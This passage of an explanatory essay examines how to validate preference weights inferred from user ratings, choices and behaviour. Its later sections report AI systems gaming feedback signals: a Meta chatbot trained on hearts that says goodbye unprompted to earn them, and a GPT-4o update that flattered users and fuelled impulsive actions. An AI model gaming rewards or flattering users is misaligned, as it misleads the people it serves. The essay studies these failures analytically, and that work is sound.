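Averaging repeat ratings raises the ceiling. The average of k ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single rating. With two ratings per answer, reliability rises from 0.64 to 0.78, and the ceiling from 0.8 to 0.88. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) studied this kind of noise in recommender systems in *I Like It... I Like It Not*. In *Rate It Again*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) used second ratings to clean existing data and reported very significant gains in accuracy. Because few users would rate everything again, they also measured the gains from repeating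 only some of the ratings.

High reliability does not show that the ratings are right. People who remember their first rating may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A bias that recurs every time is also part of what stays stable across repeated ratings. If flattery always adds 0.3 stars, the user could rate the same answers a hundred times without revealing that the bonus is a mistake.

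### How often people change their answers

Two studies measured how consistent people's moral choices were across days. Both asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the time they had waited. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger one. Each session had about 60 cases. Six of these appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would not recognise them. The last row of the table gives the share of answers that differed from the person's usual answer to the same case. Easy cases are those with a clear favourite.

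| | Boerstler and colleagues, first study | Boerstler and colleagues, second study | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 19 | 52 | 404 |
| Sessions | Up to 10 in two weeks | Up to 10 in two weeks | 3 to 5, about 45 hours apart |
| Features per patient | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Departures from the usual answer | Up to 1% on easy cases, 5% to 10% on hard ones | Up to 1% on easy cases, 12% to 14% on hard ones | 6% to 20%, with fewer on easy cases |

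These figures limit how well any model can do. In the second study, a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right about 86% to 88% of the time on the hard cases, and no model that gives a fixed answer to each case could be more accurate.

The measure also makes people look more consistent than they are. Someone who answered by coin toss at each of six showings would, on average, depart from their more frequent answer only 34% of the time, because chance alone makes one answer more frequent. The samples probably overstate consistency too. Of the 1,410 people in the larger study, the analysis includes only those who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions.

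Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues made people confirm every choice in a pop-up window, and for each repeated case people went back less than 2% of the time. On the hard cases, people also took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, with averages of 13.7 and 9.1 seconds in one case.

Close calls explain more of the inconsistency. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and calculated the difference between the values that person placed on the two patients in each case. On the hard cases, this difference had a correlation of 0.43 with how consistently the person answered.

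A person with fixed weights who follows the Bradley-Terry model would show the same pattern. The invented user picks an unflattering right answer over a flattering wrong one 80% of the time, so they choose the flattering one in 20% of repeats even though their weights never change. Rates of 6% to 20% therefore don't prove that anyone's preferences changed.

Repeats can also expose a wrong model, because the model predicts how often the user should switch on each pair. If it gives one answer in a pair an 80% chance, the user should pick that answer in all of 20 repeats only about 1% of the time. A user who does so is not choosing at random between those two answers, so the model is wrong about that pair.

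Leaving out hard cases would make people look more reliable, but it would also discard the most useful data. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close cases reveal the most about where a person switches from one option to the other. Easy cases are consistent with many different weights.

### Noise or a change of mind

A stability score cannot distinguish a person who wavers from one who changes their mind. If a user sees the same pair ten times and picks A the first five times and B the last five, the score is 50%, the same as for a user who alternates. The order of the answers helps tell these users apart. If five choices of A and five of B came in random order, only 2 of the 252 possible orders would have a single switch.

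For ratings, researchers can vary the time between repeats. The mean squared difference between two ratings of the same answer, given a time g apart, is

2σ² + D(g)

where D(g) is the mean squared change in the stable part over that time. Noise contributes the same amount after an hour as after three months, while real change usually adds more as time passes. If the difference is 1.0 after an hour and 1.6 after three months, the change in the stable part accounts for 0.6. The calculation fails if people remember their ratings from an hour ago, or if a bad mood affects a whole session.

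The kidney choices show some evidence of real drift. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's choices and found that two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, with a rank correlation of −0.12. Noise of constant strength would not produce this trend, but the effect is small.

Other evidence for changing weights could instead reflect noise. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each session, and found that two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Models fitted to a simulated chooser, who applied one rule without error, agreed on about 88%. The researchers take the gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But models of a person with fixed weights who occasionally chose at random would also agree on less than 88% of pairs, because the noise would affect each session's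 model differently. A fairer comparison would use simulated people who have known, fixed weights and make random choices about as often as real people do.

Models of different people agreed on about 74% of pairs, only slightly less often than models of single sessions from the same person. The gap would probably be larger with equal amounts of data, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and therefore contained less fitting error than the single-session models.

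A similar problem affects the finding by Keswani and colleagues that the least consistent participants greatly changed the importance they gave to different features. Their measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only grow over time, even if every change is fitting error.

When a change is real, a developer still has to decide whether to follow it. The most consistent participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired and looking for a short cut, which would make their early choices a better guide to what they want, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell which from choices alone, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. A developer could show a user their two conflicting answers and ask which one they stand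 by and why. If the user has learned that answer C was false, the new rating should replace the old one. If the user can give no reason and likes both answers about equally, averaging the two ratings is more sensible.

The choice of treatment matters most for people who change their answers often. One type of personal model was wrong 16 percentage points more often for participants whose answers and session models were both unstable than for those whose answers and session models were both stable.

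### Ratings, choices and matching

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both star ratings and choices for the same pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators rated each answer from one to five on helpfulness and other qualities, then said which answer was better and by how much. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

The two formats gave largely consistent results. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. When the helpfulness ratings were equal, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale can't capture small differences, so this need not mean that they weighed the features differently. Reward models trained from the same base model also scored about the same on RewardBench, with 93.0 for ratings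 and 92.7 for the best method using choices.

The correlation of 0.90 probably overstates how well one person's ratings and choices agree. Annotators compared the answers right after rating them, so they could easily make the two judgements match. The published preferences also average only the three most similar judgements on each pair and leave out the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely. These steps raised a measure of agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84.

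Psychologists have found that changing a question's format can change the weights people give to features. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) compared choosing with matching, in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally good. People gave more weight to the more important feature when choosing than when matching.

Suppose someone asks the user how correct a fully confident draft must be to equal a hesitant draft with a correctness of 1. The user says 0.2. This implies that 0.8 units of correctness are worth one unit of confidence, so the weights on correctness and confidence are in the ratio 5:4. The user then has to choose between the same hesitant draft and a confident one with a correctness of 0.25. By the 5:4 ratio, the confident draft is slightly better, at 5.25 to 5. But if the user's choices follow a 3:2 ratio,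 the hesitant draft wins by 3 to 2.75. A likely explanation for this difference is that people can easily justify choosing the option that is better on the more important feature, whereas to match two drafts, as in the first question, they have to work out a trade-off.

Repeating either question would not reveal the problem, because the user might answer each one the same way every time. A better test is to fit one set of weights to half of the user's choices and another to the user's star ratings, then use each to predict the remaining choices. If the first set is right 80% of the time and the second 72%, the change of format lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points, provided there was enough data to estimate both sets precisely.

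### What people say about their own weights

Researchers can also ask people directly what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who had finished all five sessions to score each feature's influence from −3 to 3, rank the features, and describe their strategy. The researchers compared these reports with each feature's importance in the fitted models.

The inferred and stated scores differed most for the people who answered most consistently. According to the models, these people used few features, but they reported that more features mattered. They may not have known how narrow their strategy was. The answer scale may also explain the gap. Someone who gives the main feature the maximum of 3 and each of the other seven a 1 has assigned only 30% of the total to the main one, even if it decided almost every case. To report a higher share, they would have to say that some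 of the other features had no influence. Rankings don't have this problem, and when they were used instead, the gap between stated and inferred importance did not differ significantly between groups.

Stated importance can also mean something different from a weight. A user may call correctness the most important feature of an answer even though it explains very little of the variation in their ratings, because nearly all the answers they see are correct. The fitted weight on correctness could still be large. A clear question has to specify a change in the feature, such as by asking how many stars an answer should lose for being wrong instead of right.

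In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared inferred features with the reasons annotators wrote for individual choices. Their method trains a small neural network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the difference between two answers with a few features from a list of 32. A language model then puts each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". The method does not use the annotators' reasons. In 5,000 pairs from one dataset, a language model judged that 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one of the four features on which the two answers differed, while 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen features that did not distinguish the answers.

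This suggests that the method finds features that people notice. It provides little evidence about the weights, because a reason that mentions emojis counts as a match whether the fitted weight on emojis is large, small or of the wrong sign. Features that did matter would not always match either, since many reasons were brief and people often cannot explain their choices accurately.

### Comparing whole rankings

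A person who cannot put numbers on features can still rank examples of behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such rankings to check a reward function. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) compares the person's ranking of trajectories, or recorded courses of behaviour, with the ranking that the reward function implies:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

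P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A TAC of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means every pair is reversed. The person doesn't have to compare every pair.

In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car gets a total reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an average reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Suppose a person would rather stay parked than take that risk, but agrees with the reward function on the other five pairs of options. The TAC is then (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Changing the crash reward to −100 lowers the gamble's average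 reward to −1, which raises the TAC to 1.

A crash reward of −1,000 would also give a TAC of 1. The coefficient uses only the order of the options, so, like an ordering of star ratings, it doesn't measure how much better one option is than another. Adding gambles with smaller chances of a crash would narrow the range of crash rewards that give a TAC of 1.

TAC does not require the true reward, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change it. Without ties, it is a rescaled predictive accuracy, equal to twice the share of pairs in the right order, minus one. A high TAC on the pairs used to set the weights is therefore only a training score.

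In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether TAC helps people choose weights. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated task of landing a craft between two flags. An expert on the research team had watched pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. Participants watched 15 of these pairs and tried to find weights that matched the expert's preferences. All of them saw the total reward their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw TAC.

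The researchers then trained landers on everyone's final weights. Landers touched down on the pad 63% of the time with weights from the group that saw the TAC, and 20% of the time with weights from the other group. The first group also reported a 30% lower mental workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The group without the TAC had five people and a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is only possible if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person's weights had worked, the group's average would have doubled.

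The study still provides a kind of evidence that can't come from agreement between two sets of responses, because landing on the pad is a result separate from the expert's judgements. It suggests that weights that reproduce an expert's ranking can be useful for training, at least when the features are adequate, which the researchers assumed they were.

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, argue that pairs of clips are too coarse to distinguish a good reward model from an excellent one. They use the clips to construct a series of policies, or ways of behaving, that starts with an imitation of the rejected clips and improves step by step towards the behaviour in the preferred ones. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) is the average rank correlation between this order and the candidate reward model's ranking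 of the same policies. In a grid world and a continuous control task, they found that PPAC reflected reward model quality better than existing measures did.

PPAC gets its extra detail by assuming that the preferred clips are the work of an expert who behaves optimally, not from more human judgements. If people picked the less bad of two poor clips, the series leads towards poor behaviour, and a reward model that correctly rated that behaviour as poor would score lower.

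### When agreement is evidence

Suppose that two methods of asking give two estimates of the weight on flattery. Each estimate is the true weight w plus a bias b and random error e, so the difference between them is

(w + b₁ + e₁) − (w + b₂ + e₂) = (b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The true weight cancels out of the difference between the two methods' estimates, and so does any bias the methods share. If flattery sways the user by 0.3 stars in ratings and by the equivalent amount in choices, the two estimates will agree but both will be wrong.

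The data from *HelpSteer2-Preference* may show an order effect. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They also rated the second answer more helpful in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. The second answers may have been better, perhaps because stronger models wrote more of them, or annotators may have favoured whichever answer they read last. Showing the same answers in reverse order would distinguish these explanations, which the agreement between ratings and choices cannot do.

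How much agreement should count depends on how likely the methods are to fail together. Take the question of whether the user would, on reflection, give flattery any positive weight, and suppose that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Two methods each get it right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%

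If half of each method's errors come from a cause that makes both wrong, the chance falls to 86%. If they always fail together, it is 80%, so the second method adds nothing.

Star ratings and choices from the same user probably share many errors, since the user reads the same flattering text both times. A direct question about flattery has different weaknesses, because people may not know how much praise affects them and may be embarrassed to admit they like it. If a user says they want some flattery and their ratings also imply a positive weight, the agreement is fairly strong evidence, because embarrassment would have pushed their answer the other way. If the user denies wanting it, the ratings may reflect a mistake, or the user may not be admitting the truth.

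Reliability helps to estimate how much of such a disagreement is noise. Suppose the answers' star ratings correlate at 0.6 with how often the same answers win in choices. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.64 and the win rates 0.81, noise alone would limit the correlation to √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72. The estimated correlation between the stable parts of the two measures is then 0.6 / 0.72 = 0.83. Most of the apparent disagreement is therefore noise, which more repeats would reduce.

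If both formats are highly reliable and still disagree, more repeats will not help. One format may distort the user's preferences, as a five-star scale does when the user would rate an answer higher than five. In that case, correcting the response model should make the two sets of weights agree. If no plausible correction does, the user may have no stable preference independent of how the question is asked, as research on constructed preferences suggests. An average of the two sets would then describe neither the user's ratings nor their choices. A developer could use the weights from the format that most resembles the assistant's task, or keep both sets and have the assistant ask the user whenever the two sets favour different drafts.

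## Choices outside the ratings and deployed systems

Star ratings, choices between answers and direct questions all rely on the user's stated opinion, so one bias can affect all three. An external criterion is a behaviour or judgement, recorded separately from the ratings, that correct weights should predict. The researcher writes down what the inferred weights imply about this criterion before looking at what people did or judged. Without a prediction made in advance, a researcher who compares the weights with twenty unrelated behaviours should expect about one match at the 5% significance level by chance.

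Suppose an assistant has a setting that switches off compliments, and its developer has inferred a weight on flattery for each of 1,000 users. If the weights reflect what people want, users with high weights should switch compliments off less often than users with low ones. This pattern would show that the weights contain some information about how people feel about compliments, but it would only test how the weights rank users. If everyone mistakenly rates flattering responses 0.3 stars too high, every weight will be too high but the ranking will stay the same. The setting is also an imperfect measure, because people who never open the menu look as if they enjoy compliments.

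### Hotel prices

Wang, Lu and Zhai (2010), in *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis on Review Text Data*, used hotel prices as a criterion. They collected 235,793 reviews from TripAdvisor and fitted a two-layer model in which the words a reviewer uses about an aspect of the hotel, such as its location, determine a hidden rating for that aspect. The overall rating is a weighted sum of seven hidden ratings plus noise, with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

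A single overall rating cannot determine seven weights, so Wang and colleagues also assume that all the weights come from one normal distribution and choose the most probable combination. Because only 780 reviews discussed all seven aspects, they merged each hotel's reviews into one long review, which left 1,850 hotels. The weights in their price comparison therefore describe hotels, each with many guests, rather than individual reviewers.

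Wang and colleagues reasoned that people on a low budget may give five stars for value to a cheap hotel, while people who want good service may give them to an expensive one. Among hotels with five stars for value, those with a high weight on value should then be cheaper. To test this, they ranked the five-star-value hotels in each of the four cities with the most hotels in their data by the ratio of the weight on value to the weight on another aspect. They then compared the average prices of the top ten and the bottom ten. Each cell gives the average price for the ten hotels with the highest ratio, then for the ten with the lowest.

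| City | Value relative to location | Value relative to room | Value relative to service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 190.7, 270.8 | 214.9, 333.9 | 221.1, 236.2 |
| Barcelona | 270.2, 330.7 | 196.9, 266.0 | 263.4, 203.0 |
| San Francisco | 214.5, 321.1 | 249.0, 311.1 | 225.3, 311.4 |
| Florence | 269.4, 298.9 | 248.9, 293.4 | 220.3, 292.6 |

Eleven of the twelve comparisons match the prediction, and the exception is value relative to service in Barcelona. The twelve are not independent, because all three columns use the same weight on value and draw on the same hotels. In the location column alone, all four cities would match the prediction by chance one time in 16. The paper does not report how much prices vary within each group of ten.

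The way the model infers weights could also produce this pattern. With only two aspects, value and location, the weight on value that exactly reproduces the overall rating is

(overall − location) / (value − location)

A hotel rated 5 for value, 4 for location and 4.5 overall gets a weight of 1/2 on value. If its location rating were 3, the weight would be 3/4. Hotels in worse locations are usually cheaper, so the weights could vary with price even if all guests wanted the same things. This would happen if guests at the cheaper hotel gave a generous overall rating because the weather was good.

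Another comparison in the paper makes this more plausible. Among hotels that cost less than $100, the ten with the best overall ratings had an average weight of 0.116 on cleanliness, and the ten with the worst had 0.294. The weight probably reflects what stood out about the hotel, since the worst hotels seem unlikely to attract guests who care two and a half times as much about cleanliness. The criterion is not fully separate from the reviews either, since "price" is one of the words the researchers used to find sentences about value.

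Wang and colleagues could check the hidden ratings more directly, because TripAdvisor's reviewers had also rated the seven aspects and the model had not used those ratings. Within a hotel, the inferred and actual aspect ratings had an average correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.56 for a model trained on the actual aspect ratings. This supports the layer of the model that infers aspect ratings, but it does not directly test the weights, which are in the other layer.

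Even if the weights were inferred perfectly, a hotel's price would reflect more than its guests' preferences. Someone who cares most about location may book a room on the outskirts because they can't afford the centre, and someone whose employer pays may stay in an expensive hotel without valuing its luxuries. A stronger test would fit weights to one traveller's past reviews and predict which of several hotels within their budget they book next.

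### Votes on citizenship

Some Swiss municipalities used to decide citizenship applications by referendum. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, including their age, education, country of origin and command of the language, and then voted in secret. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these votes with surveys about invented applicants. The researchers knew what the leaflets contained, so they could describe the invented applicants using the same features that voters had seen.

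In 2014, about ten years after the last of these referendums, 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities took the survey. The researchers randomly varied the applicants' features and used regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance of rejection. These effects are average preference weights for a population, measured in percentage points. The main analysis used respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums.

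In the real votes, country of origin mattered far more than any other characteristic. Voters were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. Highly educated applicants were about 3 points less likely to be rejected, while sex, age and years since arrival had almost no effect.

The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of five formats. Some respondents read a paragraph about each applicant and others read a table, and they saw applicants either one at a time or in pairs. In the forced-choice format they had to pick one applicant from each pair, while the other formats let them accept or reject any applicant. A separate group of students and university staff also took the forced-choice version. The table compares 21 effects from each survey with the same effects in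 the votes.

| Survey format | Average difference (points) | Largest difference (points) | Correlation of predictions with actual votes | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, pairs | 2 | 9 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Table, pairs, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.34 | – |
| Paragraph, pairs | 3 | 15 | 0.29 | 63% |
| Table, single | 5 | 19 | 0.29 | 70% |
| Paragraph, single | 4 | 17 | 0.26 | 72% |
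| Students and staff, forced choice | 7 | 28 | 0.13 | – |

The correlations are more informative than the average differences because most effects in the votes were close to zero, so a survey can have a small average difference and still miss the main finding. For example, the single-paragraph format showed no statistically significant effect of origin, yet its average difference was only 4 points. A regression fitted to the votes themselves predicted them with a correlation of 0.58, the most any weighted sum of these features could achieve. The best survey's correlation was 0.44, about three quarters of that maximum.

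The single-paragraph format looked most like the real leaflets and gave the least accurate predictions in the main sample. Hainmueller and colleagues think that comparing two applicants made people pay more attention. If 72% of respondents accept everyone without reading, each estimated effect shrinks to 28% of its size among those who read. Some of those who accepted everyone may really have approved of every applicant, but across formats the origin effects shrank roughly as the share who accepted everyone grew. The most realistic screen may therefore not give developers the ratings that best predict behaviour.

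Even the best format underestimated the overall rejection rate. Its estimates implied that voters would reject about 21% of the actual applicants, but they rejected 37%. In the linear model, the weights were nearly right, but the baseline was too favorable to applicants. This error doesn't affect how applicants are ranked, but it substantially inflates the predicted number who will become citizens.

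The ballots were secret, so nobody could compare a respondent's survey answers with that respondent's vote. In the averages, respondents who overstate the importance of origin could cancel out those who understate it. The poor result for students and university staff may be because they misjudged how they would vote, or simply because their preferences differ from the voters'.

The votes also show what people did, which may differ from what they would endorse. Switzerland's constitution prohibits discrimination by origin, and some voters may have acted on prejudices they would disown or on false beliefs about the applicants. A survey that reproduces the penalty for Turkish applicants predicts votes well, but its weights may be as mistaken as the votes. Similarly, if flattery sways a user both when they rate answers and when they choose an assistant, their choice will seem to confirm the wrong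 weight.

### One signal taken as trustworthy

Platforms record many kinds of behaviour and have to decide how strongly each one indicates what users value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) studied Twitter's notifications about tweets. Users could open a notification, reply to the tweet, watch its video, or click "See less often". The researchers used clicks on "See less often" as an anchor, a signal they trusted, and assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value. They then used the anchor to interpret the other behaviours.

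A simplified version shows how this works. Assume that users value half of all notifications. Assume also that, among the notifications they don't value, a behaviour B is equally common whether or not they click "See less often". Let p be the share of all notifications that lead to B, and q the share among those where the user clicked the anchor. Since those users did not value the notification, q is how often B follows an unvalued one, and Bayes' rule gives

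P(valued, given B) = 1 − q / (2p)

If users like the tweet after 10% of all notifications but after only 4% of those they want to see less often, a notification whose tweet they liked has an 80% chance of being valuable to them. If they open 30% of all notifications but 45% of those they want to see less often, an opened notification has only a 25% chance of being valuable. If they open 70% of those they want to see less often, the formula gives −17%, which is impossible, so an assumption must be wrong.

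Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with data from millions of users. Their simplest model assumed that behaviours were related only through their common dependence on value. It gave mostly negative probabilities, which they replaced with zero. A better model included rules such as having to open a notification before replying, but opening still counted as evidence against value. The researchers then realised that people often opened a notification to find out what it was before clicking "See less often". When they added this link to the model, the estimates changed completely. The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given one behaviour.

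| Behaviour | Simplest model | Model with the platform's rules | Model with the added link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Clicked on it inside the app | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The researchers added the link because the earlier estimates looked wrong, so the fact that the final estimates look sensible, with a reply counting for more than a click, is not an independent test of the model. Adding the link also required them to estimate how often people open notifications they value. To do this, they compared notifications sent at random with those an algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They call this method rough, and warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more of them for reasons other than value.

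The anchor is still an assumption. In the simplified example, suppose that users value one in ten of the notifications on which they click "See less often", perhaps because they like the tweets but get too many of them. The same data would then imply that a liked tweet's notification was valuable 88% of the time instead of 80%. If the figure is one in five, the probability rises to 100%. The click data cannot show which figure is right. Milli and colleagues rejected likes as an anchor for a similar reason, because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation.

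In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, choosing an anchor is a normative assumption. It fixes what "value" means in the model, so the anchor cannot also serve as a separate check. Milli and colleagues list five kinds of evidence for a measure's validity from a standard handbook on psychological testing, but they tested only whether the relationships inside the model looked as expected. They leave other checks for later, including asking users why they click, comparing the estimates with surveys about what people value, and watching what happens once a platform uses the measure to choose content.

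### Testing a change on live users

Companies often measure the effects of a change with an A/B test. They randomly assign users to the current system or a new one and compare the average outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the change must have caused any difference too large to be due to chance.

An A/B test of the new assistant is stronger evidence than predicting held-out ratings, because those ratings concern the old assistant's answers. If the new assistant starts to give confident wrong answers, the test records how users react to them, while the old data may contain almost no such answers. If the company only wants to know how the outcome changes, the test also doesn't depend on the response model being right.

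*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of both kinds at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can mark a message with a heart, and do so for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. They counted messages without a heart as negative examples, even though most users never react to anything.

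Before using the hearts, the researchers checked whether they were related to new users staying active. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the odds were 5% higher. This comparison cannot show whether good answers caused both the hearts and the return visits, or whether cheerful people are more likely to do both.

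The reward model also did well in offline tests. In pairs of messages where only one had a heart, it scored that one higher 85% of the time. These messages came from conversations later than any in the training data. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none directly trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests.

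Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in the weight of predicted hearts in the reward. The helpfulness scores in the table come from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' choices.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts in the A/B test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
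| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With a million prompts per group, the percentages correspond to about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts. The larger increase is well established. The smaller one, 9.7%, has a *p*-value of 0.034 if every prompt is treated as independent. But the test assigned users to groups, and one user can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is greater and the increase might not be significant.

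As the offline tests predicted, a higher predicted score brought more hearts, but the tests didn't show how the chatbot would get them. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a conversation. The version with the most weight on hearts began to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, for example in reply to gibberish or "ok". Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

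The A/B test alone could not reveal this problem because it counted hearts, and the farewells may have received some. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading conversations and counting words, and they found the loss of helpfulness with a separate score. They also report that their reward model distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers. They describe hearts as a practical proxy and recommend using the model only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

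### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

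OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of several reward signals. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. For example, suppose the main signal subtracts 0.2 points from a flattering answer's score, and each of three changes adds 0.08. Any one change leaves a penalty of 0.12, but all three together produce a bonus of 0.04. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though tests of the individual changes would have found nothing alarming.

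The combined update also generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add tests for sycophancy and be willing to block a launch on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results are good.

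OpenAI has not published the data behind this account, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings. The company says only that the ratings probably amplified the change, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse. The account is more reliable about the tests, because a company has little reason to invent a warning that it ignored.

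A calculation with the running example shows why more users in the A/B test would not have helped. The user's ratings give 2.25 stars for correctness and 0.75 for flattery, but suppose that on reflection they would give nothing for flattery. An update makes 40% more of the answers flattering and 10% fewer of them correct, both measured as shares of all answers. The average rating changes by

0.75 × 0.4 − 2.25 × 0.1 = +0.075 stars

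In the user's considered view, the answers have become worse by 0.225 stars. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the apparent improvement is twice its standard error with about 1,400 ratings in each group, and 17 times its standard error with 100,000. With random assignment, the test correctly measures the effect on ratings, but flattery inflates those ratings just as it inflated the ones used for training.

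OpenAI first responded, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how OpenAI measures that satisfaction. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that a version internally called "HH" became the favourite in A/B tests because users returned more often, while the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was sycophantic. People may return to an assistant because it praises them, even though returning takes more effort than clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

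A better outcome measure would be hard to improve through flattery. The developer could check the facts in a random sample of answers from each group, or ask users to rate advice again after a month, when they know how it turned out. Fact-checking doesn't measure tone, and people who followed disastrous advice may not reply to the survey. Both methods are still useful because their errors differ from those of an immediate rating. If immediate ratings rise while accuracy and later ratings fall, the developer has good reason to suspect the immediate ratings.

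### Later systems that learn from users

Some developers now limit how directly they optimise such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of conversational models already in use by the public. Models that predicted whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up agreed closely with the project's main reward model about which versions were better. The developers nevertheless found them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

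- Users often ignore a clarifying question and rate the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on their thumbs prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Many thumbs-up ratings come at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation.
- A user's satisfaction with earlier messages affects the score of the latest one.

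Differences between activities can make a bad reward model look accurate. Suppose that half of all ratings concern role-play, where 90% are positive, and half concern image generation, where 60% are. A model that scores answers by activity alone will rank a random positive example above a random negative one 70% of the time, with ties counted as half. Part of the 85% in Han and colleagues' test could have a similar source, because hearts were concentrated in certain kinds of conversation. An A/B test avoids this error if both groups have the same mix of activities.

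After a failed experiment, *CharacterFlywheel* kept the predicted thumbs and continuations as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. These predictions still influence which answers the model learns from, but they are used only alongside other scores and only to rank answers the model has already written. Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation experiments suggest that less search usually means less exploitation of errors, though a bias towards flattery would still affect the ranking.

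Another approach is to reward a system based on what users do with its output. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model, Composer, on interactions with real users and bases part of the reward on the edits the model makes. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's report, users of Composer 1.5 kept the model's edits 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A kept edit is probably a better sign of quality than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who keeps bad code has to deal with the consequences. But a programmer in a hurry may still keep code they have not read.

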